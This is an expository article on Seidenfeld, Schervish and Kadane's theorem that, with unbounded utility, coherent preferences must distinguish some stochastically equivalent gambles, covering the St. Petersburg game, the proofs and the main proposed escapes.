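# Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's theorem on unbounded utility and equivalent gambles

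## Gambles, expected utility and the St. Petersburg game

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose when the result depends on facts they don't know. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility: the person gives each possible result a number for how good it would be, multiplies each number by the result's probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. In 2009 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published a theorem showing that when those numbers have no limit, a person who can compare enough options and obeys two modest rules of consistency must strictly prefer one gamble to another that offers the same prizes with the same probabilities.

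### Gambles and states

The usual way of describing a choice under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) gives the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it straight into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is bad. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash. The condition of the egg is the *state* of the world, the omelet or the lack of one is a *consequence*, and an *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act.

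Put a number on each consequence and the act becomes a *gamble*: an assignment of a payoff to each possible state. Mathematicians call the same thing a random variable. (Usage varies. For Savage a "gamble" was a whole family of acts that share their prizes and probabilities, which is exactly the lumping-together that the theorem puts in question.)

Two gambles are *equivalent* when they pay the same amounts with the same probabilities, even if they pay differently in particular states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *Some results about unbounded expected utilities*, give an example with a fair coin. Gamble X pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and gamble Y pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. They differ in every state, but they are equivalent because each pays 1 with probability one half and 0 with probability one half. The difference between them matters when gambles are combined. X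 and Y together pay 1 for certain, while two copies of X pay 2 on heads and 0 on tails.

### Utility with and without a limit

The *expectation* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. X and Y both have an expectation of 1/2. A gamble that pays the number shown by a fair die has an expectation of 3.5, although no throw pays that amount.

The payoffs are in units of utility, which need not track money or anything else countable. Utility is *bounded* if some number lies above the utility of every consequence and another lies below them all. Suppose that n years of good life have utility n/(n + 1). Every further year is then an improvement, but no life, however long, reaches a utility of 1. If n years have utility n instead, utility is *unbounded*, because for any level of utility, some life exceeds it. Diminishing returns are compatible with both cases. The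 square root of a sum of money, for example, grows more slowly as the sum rises but still passes every limit. Utility can be unbounded without any consequence having infinite utility, since each life in the second example has a finite utility. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether utility is bounded because, as Savage showed, any two utility scales for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit.

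### Ranking gambles

A person's preferences form a *weak order* if, for any two gambles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if both strict preference and indifference are transitive. For example, someone whose preferences form a weak order and who prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and one in Paris to one in London, must prefer Rome to London. Savage's first postulate is that preferences form a weak order. He defended transitivity from his own experience. When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and he had no trouble giving up one of the three preferences. He was less sure that every pair of gambles must be comparable, since this leaves no room for indecision. He allowed that one might explore a theory without this requirement, though he guessed that the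 attempt would be unproductive.

To tell indifference from a weak preference, Savage suggested adding a small bonus to one of the two acts in every state. If the person was indifferent, any bonus, however small, should make them choose the act that has it. The test assumes that a gamble improves when it pays more in every state. *Uniform dominance* is a more cautious version of this idea. One gamble uniformly dominates another if it pays more in every state by at least some fixed positive amount. For example, a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 1 on tails uniformly dominates one that pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails. The fixed amount matters when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and one gamble pays 1/n more than another when that takes n tosses. The first gamble always pays more, but the dominance is not uniform because the difference approaches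 zero as n grows. A rule that applies only to uniform dominance is therefore weaker than one that applies whenever a gamble pays more in every state, and so is harder to reject.

*Stochastic Dominance* depends only on the chances of the payoffs, not on the states in which they occur. One gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one gamble pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails, while Y pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. The first pays more on heads and Y pays more on tails, so neither dominates the other state by state. But both have an even chance of paying at least 1, and only the first has any chance of paying 2, so it is better than Y by Stochastic Dominance.

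The companion principle, *Stochastic Equivalence*, is that equivalent gambles are equally good. Christopher Meacham, a philosopher who defends both principles, compares each to a "Moorean fact", a claim more evident than any argument against it. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, he concedes that two options with the same chances of the same utilities may still differ in many ways. One may pay in dollars and the other in pounds, or one may depend on a coin and the other on a die. It is hard to see why a person who cares only about how well things go should care about these differences. If X and Y above pay in the same goods and the coin is fair, for example, such a person seems to have no reason to prefer heads as the winning side.

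Textbooks constantly rely, often implicitly, on the assumption that equivalent gambles are equally good. Under this assumption, a theorist can leave out the states and treat preference as a ranking of probability distributions, which are lists of prizes with their chances. The theorist can then speak of "a one-in-six chance of 10" without saying whether a die, a card or the weather decides it. Schervish and colleagues point out that the standard theories all work this way, including those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann.

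Savage's system allows Stochastic Equivalence to be proved rather than assumed, at least for gambles with finitely many prizes. For two prizes it holds almost by definition. Savage defined two events as equally probable when the person does not mind which of them wins a given prize, so heads and tails are equally probable by definition if the person is indifferent between X and Y. For more prizes, he gave a proof by rearrangement. If two acts offer the same chances of the same prizes, the first can be turned into the second by exchanging prizes between equally probable events. Each exchange leaves the person indifferent, so by transitivity the person is indifferent between the two acts. The proof is valid for finitely many exchanges, but infinitely many prizes may require infinitely many exchanges, and transitivity does not cover an infinite chain.

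### The St. Petersburg gamble

The St. Petersburg game is the oldest and best-known gamble with infinitely many prizes. Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die in a letter of 1713, and the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The game is named after the St. Petersburg academy, whose journal published Daniel Bernoulli's treatment of it in 1738. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility.

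| First head on toss | Probability | St. Petersburg prize | Probability × prize | Prize plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 | 2ⁿ + 1 |

Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expectation. A version that pays nothing after the tenth toss has an expectation of 10, and one that pays nothing after the thousandth has an expectation of 1,000. The full game is at least as good as either in every state, and the same is true for any other cutoff, so its expectation exceeds every finite number. Yet every prize is finite, and the player gets no more than 4 three times in four. A person who values gambles by their expectations must therefore value this one above any prize it can pay.

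Cramer saw that the problem depends on how value grows with money, and he offered two remedies. Perhaps money beyond ten or twenty million coins brings no more pleasure, in which case utility is bounded and the expected utility is finite. Or perhaps the value of money grows as its square root. For prizes of 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the expected utility is then about 2.4, which is the value of fewer than six coins for certain. Karl Menger observed in 1934 that the second remedy fails if the prizes grow fast enough. If the nth prize is 4ⁿ coins instead of 2ⁿ, the square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite again. Modern writers therefore state the prizes directly in utility, and the gamble then exists only if utility is unbounded.

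Most discussion of the St. Petersburg game is about whether it could be sane to pay a fortune to play, but a different difficulty matters more for the theorem. In 2008 Mark Colyvan introduced a variant he called the Petrograd game, which adds 1 to every prize, as in the last column of the table. Its expectation is also infinite, since infinity plus 1 is still infinity, so a person who goes by expectations alone has no reason to choose it over the original. But it is plainly better, because it uniformly dominates the St. Petersburg gamble, paying exactly 1 more however the coin falls.

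Expectation can also fail to rank two gambles when neither dominates the other state by state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Moscow game, which has the same prizes as the St. Petersburg game but uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4. Long runs of tails are more likely, so for each prize above the lowest, the Moscow game offers a better chance of winning at least that much. Stochastic Dominance therefore ranks it higher, but both games have infinite expectation.

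Colyvan himself proposed subtracting one gamble's payoff from the other's in each state, then taking the expectation of the differences. The Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game in every state, so its advantage is 1. The method gives sensible answers even when neither gamble dominates the other. If the Petrograd game paid one unit less than the St. Petersburg game on the hundredth toss and one unit more on all the others, its advantage would still be very nearly 1. The method requires knowing which payoffs of the two gambles occur in the same state, which a list of prizes and probabilities does not show.

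### Savage and de Finetti

Savage based his theory on preferences between acts, which he required to satisfy seven postulates. The first is that preferences form a weak order. The second is a version of his *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those consequences should not affect the choice between the acts. The seventh deals with infinitely many consequences. If one act is at least as good as every consequence another act could have, then it is at least as good as that act. Savage at first left open whether utility is bounded, partly because statisticians find unbounded penalties for error convenient. In a footnote to the later edition he reported that he and Peter Fishburn had discovered, to his surprise, that the postulates already imply a bound. The St. Petersburg gamble shows why. If utility is unbounded, the gamble can have infinite expected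 utility, which makes it better than any of its prizes. So is a second gamble that gives the same prizes if an extra coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, because half of an infinite expectation is infinite. By the seventh postulate, two gambles that are both better than every consequence must be indifferent. But by the sure-thing principle the first must be strictly better, since it is equivalent to the second on heads and better on tails. Anyone who keeps all seven postulates must therefore deny that such gambles exist and accept that utility is bounded.

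The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti started from prices instead. A *prevision* for a gamble is the price at which a person would either buy or sell it, in any quantity. Previsions are *coherent* if no finite set of the bets they commit the person to brings a uniform sure loss, which is a loss of at least some fixed positive amount in every state. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2013) repeats this definition. Someone who prices both X and Y at 0.6 is incoherent, because buying the pair costs 1.2 and returns 1. De Finetti required only coherence, and payoffs may be unbounded. Some gambles then have no finite fair price. Suppose a person would buy or sell the St. Petersburg gamble at 10. Coherence fixes the price of the version that stops paying after twelve tosses at 12. Selling the first and buying the second costs the person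 a net 2, and the gamble bought never pays more than the gamble sold, so the loss is certain. The same argument works against any finite price. Schervish and colleagues therefore let a prevision be infinite, which means that the person will buy at any finite price and sell at none.

For bounded gambles, coherent prices are expectations, so equivalent gambles have the same price. But de Finetti's test compares payoffs state by state and does not refer to equivalence. Two St. Petersburg gambles on different coins both have an infinite price, so their prices don't show whether one is better. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane therefore rank gambles by their differences. X is at least as good as Y when the prevision, or price, of X minus Y is zero or more.

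## The theorem and its proof

Seidenfeld and colleagues presented a first version of the theorem in 2006 and published it in 2009 in *Preference for equivalent random variables*. The theorem rests on four assumptions about how a person ranks gambles.

### The assumptions

The ranking must be a weak order, and it must put a gamble strictly above any gamble that it uniformly dominates. The set of gambles must be closed under addition and scaling, so if it contains X and Y, it also contains X + Y, which pays the sum of the two payoffs in each state, and any multiple of X, such as 3X or −X. (Someone who holds −X pays out whatever X would bring in.) The set also contains 0, the gamble that pays nothing in every state.

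The remaining assumption, *Coherent Indifference*, is that a person who is indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between X − Y and 0. Holding X − Y means receiving X and handing over Y, so under this rule swapping one gamble for an equally good one is neither a gain nor a loss. For example, someone who is indifferent between winning 1 on heads and winning 1 on tails should also be indifferent between 0 and a gamble that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A ranking by the prices of differences, in the style of de Finetti, satisfies the rule because indifference between X and Y then means that X − Y has a price of zero.

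None of these assumptions mentions expectations, and every payoff involved is finite.

### Three St. Petersburg gambles

The paper's Example 3.1 shows the conflict in its simplest form. W is the ordinary St. Petersburg gamble, where n is the toss that gives the first head. Someone also tosses an extra coin, which doesn't affect W. If the extra coin lands heads, X₁ pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ and X₂ pays 2. If it lands tails, X₁ pays 2 and X₂ pays 2ⁿ⁺¹.

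| Extra coin | n | Probability | W | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ + X₂ − 2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads | 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tails | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Tails | 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

The gambles W, X₁ and X₂ are equivalent. X₁ pays 2 if the extra coin lands tails, which has probability 1/2. It pays 4 if the extra coin lands heads and n is 1, which has probability 1/4. In general, it pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as W does. The same holds for X₂ with heads and tails exchanged. In discussing a version of the example about numbers of happy lives, the philosopher Russell points out that a gamble like X₂ is the ordinary game played on a sequence of tosses that starts with the extra coin.

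The last column is constant because, whichever way the extra coin lands, one of X₁ and X₂ pays twice as much as W and the other pays 2. Now suppose a person satisfies both the four assumptions and Stochastic Equivalence.

1. The person is indifferent between X₁ and W, and between W and X₂, because the three are equivalent (Stochastic Equivalence).
2. So they are indifferent between X₁ − W and 0, and between W − X₂ and 0 (Coherent Indifference; closure under adding and scaling ensures that they can rank these gambles).
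3. So they are indifferent between X₁ − W and W − X₂ (weak order, by transitivity).
4. So they are indifferent between (X₁ − W) − (W − X₂) and 0 (Coherent Indifference and closure again). The gamble on the left is X₁ + X₂ − 2W.
5. But X₁ + X₂ − 2W pays 2 in every state, so they strictly prefer it to 0 (uniform dominance).

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so anyone who keeps the four assumptions must give up line 1. Since their preferences form a weak order, they must then strictly prefer one of these gambles to another with the same prizes and chances.

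The example would be impossible if the three gambles had a finite expectation. They would all have the same expectation, so X₁ + X₂ − 2W would have an expectation of zero and could not equal 2 in every state.

The argument does not settle which gamble the person should prefer. Coherence requires only that the prices of X₁ − W and X₂ − W add up to 2, so they could be 1 and 1, or 100 and −98. A person who has no reason to favour either side of the extra coin will price each difference at 1, and then both X₁ and X₂ are better than W by exactly 1.

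The conflict does not depend on the early tosses either, although nearly all the probability lies there. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider "called-off" gambles, which pay nothing unless the game lasts long enough. Suppose all three gambles pay 0 unless n is at least 11. If it is, W pays 2ⁿ as before, while X₁ and X₂ each pay 2ⁿ⁺¹ on their good side of the extra coin and 2,048 on the other. The three gambles are still equivalent. X₁ + X₂ − 2W now pays 2,048 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise nothing, so its expectation is still 2. The discrepancy stays the same size however late the payments begin.

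### The general theorem

Theorem 1 extends the result to a family of gambles, one for each whole number m from 2 upwards. The gamble for m, called W, pays 2ᵐⁿ with probability 1/2ᵐⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise pays 0. For each W, there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ other gambles, all equivalent to W, such that a person who satisfies the four assumptions cannot be indifferent between W and every one of them.

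The case m = 2 is enough to show how the proof works. W pays 4 with probability 1/4, 16 with probability 1/16, and in general 4ⁿ with probability 1/4ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1/3, so W pays nothing with probability 2/3. Its expectation is still infinite, because each prize contributes 1. An independent draw has outcomes A and B, with probability 1/4 each, and C, with probability 1/2.

| Draw | Result of W | W | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ + X₂ − 2W |
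|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wins | 4ⁿ | 4ⁿ⁺¹ | 4 | 2·4ⁿ + 4 |
| A | nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | wins | 4ⁿ | 4 | 4ⁿ⁺¹ | 2·4ⁿ + 4 |
| B | nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | wins | 4ⁿ | 0 | 0 | −2·4ⁿ |
| C | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X₁ pays 4 on B, which has probability 1/4. It pays 4ⁿ⁺¹ when the draw is A and W wins 4ⁿ, which has probability 1/4 × 1/4ⁿ. W pays the same amounts with the same probabilities, so X₁ is equivalent to W, and so is X₂. As before, Stochastic Equivalence and Coherent Indifference together make X₁ + X₂ − 2W indifferent to 0. This time the combination is not constant and can win or lose a huge amount, so uniform dominance does not apply directly.

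The proof deals with this by splitting the combination into three gambles. Let T pay 2·4ⁿ when the draw is A or B and W wins, and let S pay 2·4ⁿ when the draw is C and W wins. Let V pay 4 on A or B and nothing on C. The table shows that X₁ + X₂ − 2W is the same gamble as T − S + V. Since "A or B" and C both have probability 1/2, T and S are equivalent. By a second use of Stochastic Equivalence, the person is indifferent between T and S, and therefore between T − S and 0. The person is also indifferent between the whole combination and 0. Subtracting T − S from the combination leaves V, so the person must be indifferent between V and 0 as well.

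But V is an even chance of winning 4. Because V is bounded, coherence fixes its price at its expectation, 2. The four assumptions also yield the contradiction without prices if we apply Stochastic Equivalence once more. If V were indifferent to 0, the equivalent gamble that pays 4 on C would be too, and so would their sum, which pays 4 for certain.

For larger m, the table has more rows but the steps are the same. The prices of the differences between the other gambles and W add up to 2ᵐ⁻¹. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ of these other gambles, so on average each is worth 1 more than W, as in the coin example.

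The result also holds without a perfectly fair coin. In a *geometric* distribution, each value is less likely than the one before by a fixed ratio, as with the number of tosses needed to get heads. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the same conflict arises for any whole-number quantity whose values are, from some point on, at least as likely as those of some geometric distribution. One can cancel the payoff at each value past that point with just enough probability to make the remaining chances geometric, and the called-off version of the proof then applies.

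### Gambles with a finite expectation

Theorem 2 shows that a conflict related to the one raised by the St. Petersburg gamble, whose only coherent price is infinite, can arise for gambles whose expectation and price are both finite. Infinite value therefore does not cause all such conflicts.

Let Y pay n when the coin first lands heads on toss n. The prizes have no upper limit, but the large ones are so rare that the expectation is 2. Schervish and colleagues prove that every price for Y from 2 upwards, including an infinite one, is coherent.

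The cutoff argument rules out every finite price for the St. Petersburg gamble, but for Y it rules out only prices below 2. The version of Y that pays nothing after the tenth toss is worth about 1.99, and later cutoffs bring this lower bound as close to 2 as one likes. The argument gives no upper bound, because no bounded gamble pays at least as much as Y in every state.

Suppose a person will buy or sell Y at 10. If they buy, their winnings grow without limit as n increases, so no finite set of side bets on bounded gambles can make them certain to lose. If they sell, they receive 8 more than Y's expectation of 2. Their expected gain is still 8 after any fair side bets, so they can't be certain to lose either.

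Seidenfeld and colleagues call the amount by which a person's price exceeds the expectation the *boost*. At a price of 10, Y has a boost of 8. The boost of a sum is the sum of the boosts, and doubling a gamble doubles its boost. A bounded gamble has no boost, so changing a gamble's payoffs by a bounded amount doesn't change its boost. The boost is in effect the value that the person attaches to the remotest prizes beyond what their probabilities justify.

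The boost is very sensitive to how fast those prizes grow. Suppose Y has a finite positive boost. A gamble that pays n² instead of n then has an infinite boost, even though its expectation is only 6. This is because n² exceeds 100n for all but finitely many n, so the new gamble's boost must be at least 100 times that of Y, and the same argument works for any other multiple. A gamble that pays the square root of n must have a boost of zero, because the square root eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

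Example 3.2 shows what Stochastic Equivalence implies for boosts. Toss the extra coin again. On heads, let Y₁ pay n + 1 and Y₂ pay 1, and on tails let them trade places. Each pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, so both are equivalent to Y. And in every state

Y₁ + Y₂ − Y = (n + 1) + 1 − n = 2.

If the person is indifferent between Y₁ and Y, then by Coherent Indifference they are also indifferent between Y₁ − Y and 0. Y₁ − Y is the same gamble as 2 − Y₂, so they are indifferent between Y₂ and a sure 2. Y₂ is therefore worth exactly its expectation, and if the person is indifferent among all three gambles, none of them has a boost.

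A person who does give Y a boost must treat the three differently. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which Y is worth 10 and the other two are worth 4 and 8. The boosts are then 8, 2 and 6, and the prices are coherent because 4 + 8 − 10 = 2. Unlike in the St. Petersburg case, the person doesn't have to price the three differently and could have priced them all at 2.

Theorem 2 generalises the example to coins with any fixed chance of heads. If a person gives such a gamble a finite price above its expectation, some three equivalent gambles cannot all have the same price. The proof in the 2006 version assumes the opposite and starts with two independent gambles of this kind, which pay i and j. For a given total n, all n − 1 ways of splitting it into i and j are equally likely. The proof divides these splits into three equal groups, according to whether i is a small, middling or large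 share of the total, and sets aside the one or two splits that may be left over. It then defines three gambles, each of which pays n if the split falls in its group and nothing otherwise. These gambles are equivalent because the groups are equally likely for every n.

In the middle group, neither number is more than about twice the other. For any given j, only finitely many values of i are possible, so the payoff is bounded, and a bounded gamble has no boost. Summing over all values of j shows that the middle gamble has no boost either. In the other two groups, one number can grow without limit while the other stays small, and the boost comes from these groups. The middle gamble is therefore worth strictly less than the other two, although all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

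### Continuity

A positive boost violates continuity from below. Preferences are *continuous from below* if, whenever the payoffs of a sequence of non-negative gambles rise towards those of X in every state without exceeding them, the values of the gambles approach the value of X. The versions of Y that stop paying after ten, a hundred, a thousand tosses and so on rise towards Y in this way, and their values approach 2. If Y is worth 10, the value jumps by 8 at the limit.

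The corollary to Theorem 2 is that anyone who is indifferent between equivalent geometric gambles must give them no boost, so their preferences must be continuous from below for these gambles. Dominance then extends the result to every gamble whose large prizes are no more likely than those of some geometric gamble.

Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, reaches the same structure from a different starting point. Under a coherence condition, a person's value for a gamble equals its expectation plus a term that is zero for all bounded gambles. Cassese calls this term a "bubble" and describes it as new to the theory of choice under uncertainty, though it has the same form as the boost of 2006. The bubble disappears under an added continuity axiom, which implies that cancelling a gamble's payoff on a sufficiently improbable event barely changes the gamble's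 value.

De Finetti did not accept continuity as a requirement of coherence. Continuity implies that probability is *countably additive*, which means that the probability that some event in an infinite sequence of exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. This excludes, for example, a lottery over all whole numbers in which each number has probability zero. The theorem does not depend on such lotteries, since Seidenfeld and colleagues use only countably additive probabilities in their proofs.

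Continuity also doesn't affect Theorem 1, because the value of the shortened St. Petersburg gamble rises towards infinity as the cutoff moves later, just as continuity requires. The St. Petersburg gamble violates the *Archimedean axiom* of von Neumann and Morgenstern. This axiom implies that if Z is better than Y and Y is better than X, then X with a small enough chance of getting Z instead is worse than Y. Let X be a sure 1, Y a sure 2 and Z the St. Petersburg gamble. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinitely valuable gamble has infinite value, so no chance is small enough. Finite boosts are compatible with the Archimedean axiom, so removing both conflicts requires continuity as well.

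### Where there is no contradiction

The four assumptions are consistent with one another, even for unbounded gambles. Schervish and colleagues prove a general extension theorem for prices. If a person has priced some gambles coherently, those prices set a floor and a ceiling on the price of any further gamble. The floor is never above the ceiling, so a coherent price always exists. In 2009 they still regarded a full theory of value for the St. Petersburg case as work to be done.

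Pedersen and Alexander supply such a theory in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). They prove that any coherent ranking of some gambles extends to a complete and coherent ranking of all gambles on the same states, including the unbounded ones. The values belong to a number system that contains infinite and infinitely small numbers but follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic. W can then have an infinite value K while X₁ and X₂ each have the value K + 1, so that X₁ + X₂ − 2W is worth 2, as required. Such a ranking meets all four assumptions and violates Stochastic Equivalence.

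Unbounded utility is also consistent with Stochastic Equivalence if the set of gambles is small enough. One such set contains every gamble whose payoff has an absolute value with finite expectation. Sums and multiples of these gambles are also in the set. We can rank the gambles by expectation, and because expectations are real numbers, the ranking is a weak order. If X and Y have the same expectation, X − Y has an expectation of zero, which gives Coherent Indifference. If one gamble pays more than another by at least some fixed positive amount in every state, its expectation is higher by at least that amount, so the ranking respects uniform dominance. An expectation depends only on prizes and their probabilities, so equivalent gambles rank equally.

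Utility is unbounded in this model because the model includes Y. The model excludes the St. Petersburg gamble and similar gambles, and it gives no gamble a boost above its expectation. A contradiction requires unbounded utility together with either gambles like W or a boost.

Seidenfeld and colleagues considered a similar compromise in 2006. It admits only gambles with finite prices and requires those prices to be continuous whenever the person's probabilities are. They were not fully satisfied with it, because it would confine probabilities that are not countably additive to bounded ranges of values (technically, to compact sets). This would exclude the "improper" priors that statisticians often use, which spread belief evenly over an unlimited range.

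## Three ways to escape the contradiction

Few people want to escape the contradiction by giving up uniform dominance, because a person could then turn down a gamble that is certain to yield more utility. Most of the debate is therefore about Stochastic Equivalence, the weak order and the range of gambles.

### Dropping Stochastic Equivalence

Seidenfeld and colleagues choose this escape. They conclude that when utility is unbounded, preference depends on which states carry which payoffs, as well as on utility and probability. They don't conclude that utility must be bounded. They want a theory between Savage's, which implies a bound and which they find too restrictive, and de Finetti's, which allows any price from 2 upwards for Y and which they find too permissive.

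This escape has much in its favour. It changes nothing for gambles with finitely many prizes, where Savage's proof by exchanging prizes still works. It also protects a person from a sure loss. Someone who thinks W, X₁ and X₂ equally good would willingly swap X₁ for W, or X₂ for W, but making both swaps would leave them 2 poorer in every state. A person who values W at K and the others at K + 1 will refuse both swaps.

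Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne drew the same lesson in 2016. Meacham reports that they used the theorem and a related example from James Joyce to argue against both Stochastic Equivalence and Stochastic Dominance. Their own theory extends Colyvan's method of taking differences state by state, and lets the value of a difference be an interval instead of a single number. Suppose someone adds up a gamble's expected gains and losses in order of size, and the running total keeps moving between 1 and 2 without settling. The gamble has no expectation, but the interval from 1 to 2 lies above zero, so it is reasonable to call the gamble better than nothing.

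Nicholas Smith had rejected Stochastic Equivalence two years earlier for a different reason. He argued against "evaluative compositionality", the claim that the probabilities and utilities of a bet's outcomes should entirely determine how much a person values it. Smith holds that a person may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, and according to Meacham he rejects the principle because it conflicts with this proposal. His argument therefore depends on the proposal, and both Meacham and the philosopher Alan Hájek find many of its implications implausible.

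The main objection to this escape is that the gambles depend only on fair coins. W and X₂ are the same game, except that X₂ counts the extra coin as its first toss. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, points out that if one is better than the other, it matters which of the two sequences decides the prize. He finds this untenable. Each extra coin at the front also adds exactly 1 to the game's value for a person who favours neither of its sides. To such a person, a St. Petersburg game that starts with the first toss is worth 100 more than one that ignores the first hundred tosses.

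A defender can reply that W and X₂ are alike only when taken separately. Someone who switches from W to X₂ gains 2ⁿ if the extra coin lands tails and loses 2ⁿ − 2 if it lands heads. For every n, the gain is 2 larger than the equally likely loss, so the switch looks favourable. But this reply doesn't cover a third St. Petersburg gamble, played with an unrelated coin. Switching from that gamble to W gives the same chances of gains and losses as switching from it to X₂. Yet if X₂ is better than W, someone whose preferences form a weak order cannot be indifferent to both switches.

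Russell thinks Stochastic Equivalence can be questioned. Suppose an ideally sharp dart has probability zero of hitting one particular point. A prospect that spares a child from malaria if the dart hits that point is stochastically equivalent to a prospect of nothing, yet it may be better. He is therefore open to a stricter test of when two prospects are alike, but he expects gambles such as W and X₂ to pass any plausible version.

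The theory that Seidenfeld and colleagues wanted would need more detail on how to value such gambles. In 2013 Schervish and colleagues showed that de Finetti's coherence, extended to infinite prices, does not depend on betting. In de Finetti's second test, a person forecasts the payoff of each gamble and receives a penalty equal to the square of the error. The forecasts fail if some rival set of forecasts would lower the total penalty in every state by at least a fixed amount. De Finetti had proved that this test agrees with his betting test for finite values, and Schervish and colleagues extended the result to infinite values and to many other penalties.

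Their extended theory is still very permissive. They describe a person who prices one gamble at infinity and another at minus infinity, so the person would sell the second at any finite price but would never buy it at one. Any price for the sum of the two gambles is then coherent, including infinity and minus infinity.

Pedersen and Alexander's theory can make coherence more demanding because it works with different standards of dominance. For example, it can require a person to prefer a gamble that pays more in some states and no less in any, even if the advantage is not uniform. Its values are series of powers of an infinitely small number, and which of two series is greater depends on the largest power at which they differ. The theory can therefore separate K from K + 1. But it does not single out one coherent way of extending a person's preferences, so it does not determine how much better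 X₁ and X₂ should each be than W.

### Dropping the weak order

Meacham keeps Stochastic Equivalence and gives up the weak order, of which Savage himself had doubted one part, the requirement that every pair of gambles be comparable. Meacham's theory compares gambles by lining up their payoffs from worst to best, without regard to the states in which they occur. For each number p between 0 and 1, let u(p) be the payoff at that point in the line. For W, u(p) is 2 over the first half of the line, 4 over the next quarter, 8 over the next eighth and so on. The advantage of X over Y is then

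∫₀¹ [u_X(p) − u_Y(p)] dp.

Equivalent gambles have identical lines, so neither has an advantage. If the Petrograd and St. Petersburg games use different coins, the differences between them include infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so Colyvan's method gives no answer. Meacham's method still gives the Petrograd game an advantage of 1.

To explain where the theorem goes wrong, Meacham distinguishes two relations that Seidenfeld and colleagues treat as one. They count a person as indifferent between two gambles whenever the person prefers neither. Meacham calls this absence of preference the *no-victor* relation. It includes every case of *parity*, in which the gambles have the same value. For example, a fair bet that wins or loses 2 is on a par with getting nothing, and adding any bonus to the bet, however small, makes it better than nothing. But the no-victor relation also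 holds between some gambles that are not equal in value.

X₁ − W and 0 are a pair of the second kind. X₁ − W wins 2ⁿ if the extra coin lands heads, and on tails it pays 2 − 2ⁿ, which is a loss whenever n is more than 1. The expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Ignoring all gains and losses above some limit doesn't produce a stable answer, because the expectation of the rest is close to 1 for some limits and close to 1/2 for others, no matter how high the limits go. Meacham concludes that neither X₁ − W nor 0 is better and that they aren't equal.

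He then shows that the no-victor relation is not transitive. Let D be a double-or-nothing bet on W, which pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the extra coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. D − W has no victor against 0, for the same reason as X₁ − W. But X₁ − W is clearly better than D − W, since it pays the same on heads and 2 more on tails. Similarly, one person can be plainly taller than another even though neither is clearly taller or clearly shorter than a third person seen far away.

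The proof of the theorem therefore fails on either reading of "indifferent". If "indifferent" means that neither gamble is preferred, the person is indifferent between X₁ − W and 0 and between 0 and W − X₂, but it does not follow that the person is indifferent between X₁ − W and W − X₂. If it means parity, the proof fails one step earlier, because X₁ and W are on a par but X₁ − W and 0 are not, which makes Coherent Indifference false. Meacham attributes the contradiction to the weak-order assumption, but on the parity reading Coherent Indifference also fails in his theory.

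The theory has some strange consequences, which Meacham accepts. D pays nothing with probability 1/2, while W pays 2 with probability 1/2, and their chances of every larger prize are the same. W therefore beats D by Stochastic Dominance, with an advantage of 1, so a person who could keep W is not permitted to accept double or nothing at even odds. Now let D′ be the same bet with heads and tails exchanged. The average of D and D′ is W in every state, so W is better than both D and D′ even though it is their average.

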